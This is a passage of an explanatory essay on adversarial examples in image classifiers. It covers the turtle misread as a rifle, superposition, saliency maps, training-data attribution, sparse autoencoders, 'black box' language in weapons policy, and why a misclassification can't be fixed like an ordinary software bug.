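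Even the indicator is disputed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a network effectively uses. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut that number by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across smaller networks, the number tended to fall when the task was hard or the network narrow, and to rise when the network had spare capacity. If superposition alone explained the vulnerability, adversarial training should have lowered the number everywhere. Both results depend on sparse autoencoders, whose feature counts vary with their settings.

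Stevinson and colleagues have the most direct evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability. They built a simple classification task in which they knew the true label of every possible input. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, in nearly the direction that the overlaps predicted. The overlaps also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When inputs for different classes varied independently, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of classes appearing together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred.

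The effect is weaker in realistic classifiers. When a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had to pass everything through two numbers, the overlaps between labels closely predicted the side effects of an attack on other labels (a correlation of 0.89), but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten numbers for the ten labels, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

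A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026), tries to join the two accounts. Elimadi gave the toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, calling the weak ones non-robust. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas without it the network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. So adversarial training may reduce superposition by discarding non-robust features. But the setup nearly guarantees that the network will drop them. By the paper's recipe, the attacker can shift an input by a distance of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the network gains little from keeping features that the attack can wipe out completely.

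### Misled by photos that nobody altered

Faint patterns might also mislead a network without any attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. The ordinary network was better overall and was the only one to get 5,002 of the photos right, but only the adversarially trained network was right on another 2,140, or 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail in these 2,140 photos pulls the ordinary network towards a wrong label. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

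Some of that recovery comes from how the photos were selected. The set contains only photos that the ordinary network got wrong, so that network scores zero on it and any change can only raise the score. A second ordinary network trained from another random start would also get some of them right. Filtering isn't a remedy, because it corrected about 680 of these photos but caused errors on about 4,900 of the 33,071 that both networks had classified correctly.

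The misleading detail also depends heavily on the photo it comes from. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it into other photos, the network repeated the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Trimming 2% off the edges removed 738 photos from the group of 2,140 and added 873 new ones. A developer who collected the failures and fixed them one by one would be working from a list that changes with the framing.

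In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied which parts of an unaltered photo a network needs. They repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence, stopping at the smallest set that was still enough. For CIFAR-10 photos, the networks stayed at least 99% confident with an average of fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 of 1,024, even though those pixels meant nothing to people.

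Carter and colleagues used InceptionV3 for ImageNet. The pixels that kept the network more than 90% confident often lay along the borders of the photo, away from the object. According to the MIT EECS article *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, the network recognised traffic lights and street signs by particular backgrounds, edges or patterns of sky. The researchers call this overinterpretation, and note that it differs from an adversarial example because every remaining pixel has its original value.

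Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the leftover pixels, 5% of each CIFAR-10 photo or 10% of each ImageNet photo, and these networks were nearly as accurate as those trained on whole photos. They take this to mean that the pixels are valid clues in the datasets. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first network chose the pixels to support its own answer, and the choice of pixels can reveal that answer. The pixels also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from another random start, managed only 25.8% on the same pixels.

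### What each explanation implies for a fix

If adversarial examples were only bugs, ordinary improvements in training would remove them. More data, less overfitting and cleaner labels should all help, as stopping early did in Nakkiran's black-and-white task, with no reason to expect a loss of accuracy. Sharpness-aware training is one such fix. In the table above, it helps against changes of 1/255, but at 3/255 accuracy is down to 7.5%.

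If the network relies on real but fragile patterns, a developer who wants to fix its errors has to stop it from using information that helps on ordinary photos, which should lower accuracy. On the medical tissue slides, adversarial training did lower accuracy, from 88.6% to 76.1%. But it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the slides with noise, blur and similar damage, so the better choice depends on the images the model will be used on.

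Another option is to remove the fragile patterns from the training photos. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each photo to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on the rebuilt photos gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The fragile patterns had returned because the new network learned its own way of classifying the cleaned photos.

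If superposition is the main cause, a robust network needs more space to store the same features. Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off in which a robust network stores fewer features and so can do less. The results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggest that a wider network might avoid some of that loss, because it has room to add features that help it withstand attacks.

Carter and colleagues blame overinterpretation more on the data than on the networks. Averaging several networks, or hiding random pixels during training, made the few pixels the networks relied on somewhat more meaningful. Carter told MIT EECS that the datasets would have to change, which may mean photographing objects in controlled settings against backgrounds that offer no clues about what the objects are.

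## Can anyone find out why the network said "rifle"?

If networks rely on real patterns that people can't see, a developer would want to know which pattern on the turtle's shell led to "rifle". Whether anyone can find out depends on what the developer would accept as an answer.

InceptionV3 is free to download, so anyone can feed it a photo of the turtle and print every step of the arithmetic between the pixels and the label. There are about five billion steps, and reading one per second, day and night, would take about 158 years.

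The cause is also known. Athalye and colleagues searched for a texture that would raise the score for "rifle", found one and printed it. This fully explains how the error came about, but the explanation would be the same if they had chosen "teapot" as the target.

The rifle label still lacks an explanation that would let a person predict the next error. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a model that did have one. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research worked on the model, which estimated how likely pneumonia patients were to die and had learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but asthma patients get care faster, so fewer of them died. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running the model, that it will underrate the danger to asthma patients. Athalye and colleagues had no comparable explanation for the turtle.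 A person who sees a new shell pattern can't tell in advance whether InceptionV3 will label it a turtle, a rifle or a teapot.

Researchers have looked for such reasons in the pixels, in the training photos and inside the network.

### Which pixels mattered?

Attribution means assigning credit for an output to parts of whatever produced it. When the parts are pixels, the result is usually a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the pixels with the most credit are brightest.

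The simplest map shows the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel. In the four-pixel picture from the Stanford lecture, the gradients for "dog" are just the weights, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, so the third pixel would be brightest on the map. But multiplying each weight by the brightness of its pixel shows that the second pixel contributes 300.3 to the score and the third only 50.4. Both maps are correct. The gradient shows which pixel would raise the score most if it became slightly brighter, and the product shows how much each pixel contributes to the current score.

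Deep networks add another difficulty. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, although nothing else could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, to the real picture $x$:

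$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. The credits for all the pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property called completeness.

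The baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit however the network uses them. This is a problem for explaining "rifle", since many rifles are black. The choice of path matters too. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They relied on mathematical requirements because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network.

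Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, described a test that catches some bad saliency methods. They replaced the weights of a trained InceptionV3 with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. If a saliency map reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

| Method | How it assigns credit | After randomising the weights |
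|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Slope of the score for each feature in the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | As described above | Outline of the object remained, but the signs of the credits were scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Map hardly changed |

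In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so the labels had no real connection to the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network or labels. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. So a map that neatly traces the turtle's shell might look like a good explanation but be nearly the same for a network that had learned nothing.

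Later researchers disputed how much this test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that the test rewards noise, since a map of random static changes completely every time and so scores very well. They also blurred parts of photos to see which maps best predicted the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation predicted it better than the plain gradient did, even though it fails the randomisation test.

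One reason is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of lake, that patch still can't affect the network's output, so a good map should stay partly the same. This defence doesn't apply when every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in guided backpropagation even then. The test is therefore better for ruling out a method than for ranking the methods that pass.

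A map can also change when the label doesn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photos that a network labelled correctly and searched for small pixel changes that would alter the map but keep the label. In one photo of a trailer truck, they made the map highlight a cloud above the truck, and the label remained "trailer truck". The largest change to any value was 8 out of 255. Even random changes of that size replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important. Even integrated gradients, the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, was vulnerable.

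This happens because these networks are built from flat pieces. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, when the input crosses from one piece to the next, the score hardly changes but its slope jumps, and gradient maps depend on the slope. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps are correct both before and after the change, because the network is sensitive to different pixels at the two points. They attribute the fragility to the network. That is fair to the method, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a reason that also holds for the next photo.

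*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. Both methods are complete and linear. Linear means roughly that when inputs contribute separately to a score, each gets the credit it would get alone. Someone who uses such a method to predict how a network of ordinary complexity would respond to a change can do no better than guess, unless they know more about the network.

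An example with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Between them, one score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another rises from 0 to 3 by the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients gives the input a credit of 1 in both cases, because the credit must equal the total change. But if the input increases slightly from 2, the first score rises and the second falls. The plain gradient would distinguish them, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that simple local methods are often more reliable for such questions.

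They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the turtle, that could mean repainting one patch of the shell at a time in the original colours and checking when the network stops answering "rifle".

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that adversarial training gives a ResNet-50 saliency maps with fewer bright pixels, which match what people see better than the speckled maps of an ordinary network. For small networks, the paper shows that this happens because adversarial training in effect penalises the total size of the gradients, which pushes many of them towards zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that the maps become sparser but finds that adversarial training can also make them less stable, and proposes smoothing the network's internal features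 to fix this. Neither result directly helps explain the turtle's misclassification, because a clear map of a retrained network explains that network and not the InceptionV3 that classified the turtle as a rifle.

Even a perfect map of which parts of the shell raised the score for "rifle" would have limited value, because a person looking at those parts would still see odd colours on a turtle.

### Which training photos mattered?

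Since the weights come from training photos, another approach is to ask which photos are responsible for a label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* frames this as how the prediction for this picture would have changed if one photo had been missing from the training set.

The direct way to find out is to remove the photo and train again. Doing this for every photo in ImageNet would take more than a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the answer from the trained network instead, with a formula from statistics. The influence of training photo $z_i$ on the loss for test photo $z_t$ is

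$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient that training uses. $H$ is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. It is there because a photo can push the weights further where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has only one weight and always predicts that weight's value. Its loss is half the squared error. Training it on 100 numbers that average 3 gives a weight of 3. If the test number is 2, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. One of the training numbers is 13, which has a gradient of 3 − 13 = −10. The curvature is 1, so the influence of 13 on the test loss is −1 × −10 = 10. A positive influence means that counting 13 more heavily in training would raise the test loss. Removing it should therefore lower the test loss by about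 10/100, from 0.5 to 0.4. Retraining on the other 99 numbers gives a weight of 2.899 and a test loss of 0.404.

The estimate is much harder to make for a deep network. For InceptionV3's 23.9 million weights, $H$ would have about 570 trillion entries. Koh and Liang trained only the network's top layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 photos of each. Some of the photos that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photos of dogs. A person choosing influential photos by eye would probably have picked similar fish.

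These lists are as fragile as saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the top layer of InceptionV3 to distinguish roses from sunflowers, then slightly altered the test photos, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. On average, only two of the five most influential training photos stayed in the top five. For one altered sunflower, the network became even more confident that it was a sunflower, but the training photos ranked as most influential were now roses instead of sunflowers.

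Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who helped to make the turtle, have worked on a more exact method. In *MAGIC* (2025), they treat the whole of training as one long calculation and compute its gradient. Each training photo gets a number $w_i$ that sets how much it counts, normally 1. If $f(w)$ is the trained network's output for a test photo, then the predicted output after removing a set of photos $S$ is

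$$f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivatives in this formula are called metagradients. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the predictions almost perfectly match the effect of actually removing the data.

That is a great improvement, but it still takes a lot of computation. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation takes $T + T \log T$ training steps for a training run of $T$ steps. InceptionV3 trained for about four million steps, so with a base-2 logarithm the calculation would take about 92 million, or 23 times as many as the original training. Storing more of the intermediate states would reduce this. The calculation also has to start again for every test photo, and it only works if training is smooth, meaning that a slightly different weighting of the photos leads to a slightly different network.

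The method is precise partly because it answers a narrow question. It fixes the random starting weights and the order of the photos, so its scores hold only for that one training run. *MathaMAGICal* warns that the ranking may not carry over to a run with another random start. A developer who removed the photos that caused the error and retrained from a new random start could find that different photos now caused it.

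Adding up the scores of individual photos can also mislead. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the sum ignores interactions between photos. If two training photos are almost identical, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the label. Each photo would then score near zero.

Methods that need less computation look for training photos that resemble the test picture, but as with the edge detector, their explanations can look right without having anything to do with the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared methods for tracing the output of image generators back to their training data. Methods that used only visual similarity and ignored the generator still ranked plausible photos at the top, but they did relatively poorly when the researchers removed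 the listed photos and measured the effect.

For the turtle, even an exact list of the training photos behind the error might not help. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photos per label. If "rifle" depends on faint patterns that many of the gun photos share, as the relabelling experiment suggests, then no small group of photos is responsible, and a developer would learn only that the error came from the gun photos in general.

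### What is going on inside?

The remaining approach is to find the learned features the network used and name them. In principle this is the most promising, because a reason like "the network treats wood grain as evidence of a rifle" would let us predict errors on wooden tables.

The difficulty is that, because of superposition, a single number in a layer may rise for several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. If $a$ is a layer's list of numbers for one picture, the autoencoder learns a large set of directions $d_j$ and, for each picture, strengths $z_j$ that are zero or positive. It adjusts them to minimise

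$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the layer, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

Suppose a layer has just two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three directions: "barrel" at (1, 0), "shell" at (0, 1) and "wood grain" at (0.6, 0.8). If a picture produces the values (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with "barrel" at a strength of 0.6 and "shell" at 0.8, or with "wood grain" alone at 1. The strengths add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, and training favors the smaller sum, so the autoencoder uses "wood grain". People name each direction by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common.

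Work on InceptionV1, an older relative of the turtle's network, shows how good this kind of explanation can get. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traced a car detector back to the features that feed it. The detector's weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and count against the reverse arrangement. A person can understand these weights and predict that an upside-down car will activate the detector less. Researchers call such a group of connected features a circuit.

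*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), another study of InceptionV1, found the kind of explanation that is missing for the turtle. The researchers mapped the patterns the network responds to and noticed that one of the patterns favouring "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, the network labelled it a great white shark. They had predicted the mistake from their understanding of the network and produced it without a gradient search.

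Liv Gorton (2024) extended this work in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using sparse autoencoders to find detectors for curves at angles that earlier researchers, who had studied one neuron at a time, had missed.

The same tools could be applied to the turtle. A researcher could run the plain turtle and the altered one through InceptionV3, list the features whose strengths differ, and switch them off one at a time to see which removals restore the right label. Most of the runner-up labels were other guns, which suggests that the list would include some gun features.

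The list could be long, though, because a strong attack can activate far more features than an ordinary photo does, as Gorton and Lewis found. If the label depends on a slight push to each of 200 features, a list of them all starts to get as hard to read as the arithmetic. The baseball worked as an explanation because one visible pattern made a large difference, but a gradient search isn't limited to a single pattern or to visible ones.

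The features may also miss what caused the error. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the network's responses to ordinary photos, and it never reproduces a layer's activity perfectly. An attack could work partly through the activity that the autoencoder leaves out, which no named feature describes. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so two developers could get different lists for the same turtle.

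Errors on photos that nobody has altered are also hard to explain, even though no optimiser has spread them over hundreds of features. Zhang and colleagues found misleading fine detail in such photos, but it almost never produced the same wrong label in other photos. Naming that detail would have explained the error in one photo but been almost no help in predicting errors in others.

### What policy texts mean by a "black box"

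Communications of the ACM defines a black box as a device that one can view only in terms of its inputs and outputs, without knowledge of its internal workings. InceptionV3 doesn't fit that definition, because anyone can inspect its weights. In policy documents, "black box" usually means something closer to a system whose output comes without an explanation.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on human control of weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect people in war, calls neural networks black boxes because people don't know how or why they produced a given output. It cites the turtle as a mistake no human would make, and says that deliberate deception would be a particularly acute problem in war. The report also distinguishes narrow predictability, where a user knows how a system works, from broad predictability, where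 a user knows what will happen when it operates. A simple landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because anyone can understand how it works but whoever lays it can't know who will step on it.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a similar concern. In its study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) sums up the aim as AI that does what people expect, for reasons they can understand. UNIDIR acknowledged in the study's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), that the meanings of "predictable" and "understandable" were still significantly ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) stress that opacity makes it hard in practice to diagnose errors and investigate possible violations of the laws of war. They call explainability an unresolved technical problem.

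These ideas are now moving towards law. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that a legal requirement of this kind would rule out some ways of building weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) urges governments to keep a passage in a draft United Nations text that requires such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

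Those four words set very different requirements. Traceability is achievable, since an operator can store the picture, the weights and the scores and later reproduce a decision exactly. Testing provides evidence of reliability under the test conditions, but an enemy looking for the worst case will not stay within them. Explainability is the weak point because, if a treaty doesn't define it, a manufacturer could attach a saliency map to every decision and claim to have complied, even if the map would look the same for a network with random weights. A better requirement would be that people who have seen the explanations can predict the system's mistakes on new pictures more accurately than people who haven't.

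### Can people explain their own recognition?

A common objection is that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Someone who recognises a turtle can't describe how their visual system did it, and the reasons they give, such as the shell and the flippers, may be made up afterwards. If anything, the network is easier to examine, because we can print out its arithmetic and compute its gradients, which we can't do for a person's brain.

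The objection's arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to demand a complete account from either. But people can already predict most of each other's visual mistakes without one. Drivers know from their own eyesight that other drivers see badly in fog and may miss a dark coat at night. That experience doesn't help them predict a network's errors. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, even robust networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

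A person's stated reasons can also be tested. Someone who says they recognised the turtle by its shell should have more trouble when the shell is covered, and if they don't, they were wrong about their reason. Researchers can test a network's explanations in the same way, and much of the evidence against saliency maps comes from such tests. Critics object that many of these explanations fail tests that "it has a shell" would probably pass.

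How much explanation is enough also depends on who needs it. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Communications of the ACM that a consumer wants a gadget to work, a programmer wants to know why certain inputs lead to certain outputs, and a lawyer wants to know who is liable. The principal at Kenwood High School could have done without an explanation of the detector's features if the alert's cancellation had been impossible to miss, but a developer trying to prevent another false alert would need one.

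Caruana guesses in the same article that people will end up holding machine learning to a higher standard than they hold each other, and he points to how safe automation has made flying. A higher standard makes practical sense for image models because a guard who mistakes a snack bag for a gun does so at one school, while a single model may process video from thousands of cameras, with the same weakness at each one.

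## Why can a developer not correct the mistake as a programmer corrects a bug?

Programmers usually fix a bug by reproducing it, locating its cause, changing the code and testing again. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A programmer enters an order for 50 euros and sees the charge. They follow the calculation to a line that gives free delivery if the total is greater than 50, change "greater than" to "at least", and enter the order again. Then they run the shop's other tests, which should give the same results as before, because the change affects only orders of exactly 50 euros.

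| Step | Delivery charge | Turtle read as a rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Enter an order for 50 euros | Give InceptionV3 the same photo again |
| Locate | Find the line with the wrong comparison | No line of code or single weight stands for "turtle" |
| Change | Edit that line | Train again with different data or settings |
| Retest | Other orders come out as before | Any label on any photo may have changed |

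The turtle's misclassification is easier to reproduce than many ordinary bugs, some of which appear only when two events happen in a particular order. With the same photo and weights, InceptionV3 outputs "rifle" every time.

The first difficulty is finding the cause. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) uses "failure" for wrong behaviour that someone can observe, and "bug" for its cause, which is also the place to correct it. Reading the turtle as a rifle is an obvious failure, but nobody has found a bug in this sense. A developer can pause InceptionV3 after any layer and print its output. The nearest thing to a line of code for "rifle" is the last layer's weighted sum for that label, with its 2,048 weights, but the network uses the same weights to recognise real rifles. The earlier layers help to compute the scores for all 1,000 labels. Backpropagation would give the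 rate at which each of the 23.9 million weights affects the "rifle" score for this photo, but a great many of those rates would not be zero, so the list would be too long to locate the cause.

A developer who did suspect one weight would also have nothing to compare it with. The programmer can see that the line of code breaks the shop's rule, "free delivery from 50 euros". There is no such rule for which pictures show turtles, only a collection of labelled photos. If a weight is 0.013, nothing shows that it should have been 0.011. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), which presents a tool for inspecting networks during and after training, states more cautiously that in deep learning there is often "no definite connection between an error and its source".

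### What a developer can change

Developers normally leave a model's weights to training. Some researchers do change chosen weights directly, but this isn't the usual way to build or repair a classifier. People often say that developers can adjust only the data, the features and the parameters of a model. This is misleading because "parameters" in technical writing usually means the weights. The claim makes sense only if the word means the settings, such as the learning rate.

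The word "features" suggests that the developer decides what the model looks for. That was true of older vision systems and is still true of many models that work on tables of records. In the pneumonia model that Caruana worked on, a history of asthma was an input feature, and the team could have dropped it. In the Communications of the ACM article, Caruana advised against dropping it too early. Other entries in a patient's record are correlated with asthma, so the model can learn the same false lesson from them without the asthma column, and the developers can no longer see it happening.

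A deep image classifier has no input like the asthma column, because its inputs are pixels and it learns nearly all its features in training. The developer still controls the preprocessing, which includes resizing and cropping the photos, putting the pixel values on a common scale, and adding flipped or brightened copies to the training set. Blurring the input might weaken some misleading patterns, but the turtle's makers designed its texture to survive noise and changes of light. The filtering that Zhang and colleagues tried also caused more errors than it corrected.

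The architecture, the loss and the other settings affect everything the network learns, so none of them applies to turtles alone. One developer whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed suggested a loss that forces easily confused classes further apart. That might help separate turtles from rifles, but it would also change how the network separates every other pair of classes.

A programmer can still edit and debug the ordinary code that runs after the network and determines how its scores are used. For example, the code could hide the label "rifle" unless its probability is above 95%. Companies have made changes like this when they needed a quick fix.

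### Teaching the network this turtle

A developer can target the turtle only by changing the training data. The developer could print the toy, photograph it 1,300 times from all sides (about as many photos as ImageNet has for each label), file the photos under one of the five turtle labels and train InceptionV3 again from the start. The new photos would make up about 0.1% of the collection, so one would appear in roughly every 31 batches, and training would use each of them 100 times. The network would almost certainly learn to label this turtle correctly, because the turtle's strange colours are a very reliable clue.

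A simplified example shows why the attackers could then make another turtle. Let $s$ be the score for "turtle" minus the score for "rifle", and suppose it depends on two patches of the shell:

$$s = 1 + 6a + 6b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the brightness of the patches, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.1 in either direction. The plain turtle has $s = 1$, so the network calls it a turtle. Darkening both patches by 0.1 gives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which makes it a rifle. The developer adds the darkened turtle to the training photos with its correct label, and suppose training now produces

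$$s = 1 + 6a - 6b$$

The darkened turtle scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 1 and the plain one also scores 1, so the network classifies both correctly. But an attacker who darkens the first patch and brightens the second brings the score back to −0.2.

Training could instead have reduced both weights from 6 to 4 and kept their signs. The lowest score an attacker could produce would then be 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still classified as a turtle. Ordinary training favours the fragile solution over this safer one because the fragile one gives the darkened turtle a higher score (1 instead of 0.2) and therefore a lower loss. To favour the safer one, training would have to include the new worst case each time the weights change, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

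A real network has millions of weights, which leaves far more room for a second pattern. The attackers would download the new weights, run the same search and print another toy. Each round also takes the developer much more computation than the attacker. Athalye's search for a cat picture that was still classified as "guacamole" when rotated took 300 steps with 10 views each, or 3,000 gradient computations. Training InceptionV3 takes about 128 million, one for each photo in each of the 100 passes, which is roughly 40,000 times as many. A printed object probably needs a longer search than a flat picture, but the difference is very unlikely to be that large.

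Adding misclassified images to the training data also tends to help less than a developer would hope, as Hendrycks and colleagues found when they trained ResNet-50 on their difficult photos.

### The same code and data, a different network

A programmer who builds a program twice from the same code expects the same program. But a developer who trains a network twice with the same code and photos usually gets two different networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the photos in random order. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies how different such networks can be, and calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

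One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. It has two unknown numbers: the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease, and the number of days $D$ for which they stay infectious. In the first weeks almost everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infections grows at a rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

A researcher can estimate this difference from the early data, but not the separate values of $\beta$ and $D$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 10$ the rate is 0.4 a day, and with $\beta = 1.4$ and $D = 1$ it is also 0.4. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 48% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. The researcher's forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

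D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. The copies' accuracy was 75.9% on average, with a spread of only about 0.1 percentage points. Yet two copies disagreed on average about 16% of the test photos, or about 8,000 out of 50,000. On some of these photos, both networks were wrong but gave different labels. On the rest, one was right and the other wrong, but each was right about equally often, so their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

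Engineers sometimes say that in machine learning "changing anything changes everything". A developer who retrains a similar network from scratch to correct one turtle's label should expect thousands of other labels to change, even if adding the turtle photos has no side effects of its own.

The copies differed more on harder photos. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, pairs of networks gave different labels to 51% of the photos. On heavily pixelated ImageNet photos, the networks' accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a spread of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on ordinary photos. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated photos.

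Starting from existing weights probably reduces the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also compared 30 copies of a larger network that started from the same weights, already trained on a much bigger collection, and were then trained further on ImageNet. Pairs of these copies disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary test photos and 25.3% of ObjectNet photos. The larger network was also more accurate, at 86.2%, and accurate networks have fewer errors to disagree about, so the shared starting point can't explain the whole reduction.

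This also complicates the retest. If the retrained network labels the toy "turtle", the 1,300 new photos may be the reason, but a new random start might have been enough. In a simplified network that D'Amour and colleagues analysed mathematically, a small shift designed against one trained copy tripled its error but hardly affected another copy that was just as accurate. Real networks share more of their weaknesses. About half of the standard adversarial examples in Nakkiran's experiment also fooled a newly trained network. To tell whether the photos made the difference, the developer would have to train a second network without them and compare the two.

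D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour a model must have and testing it separately from accuracy. One kind of test uses pictures that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. For the turtle, a developer could take a few thousand photos of animals, repaint each animal in random colours and count how often the label changes to a weapon. This would show whether retraining had changed more than the label of one toy, though it wouldn't find the worst case as a gradient search does.

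### What developers do in practice

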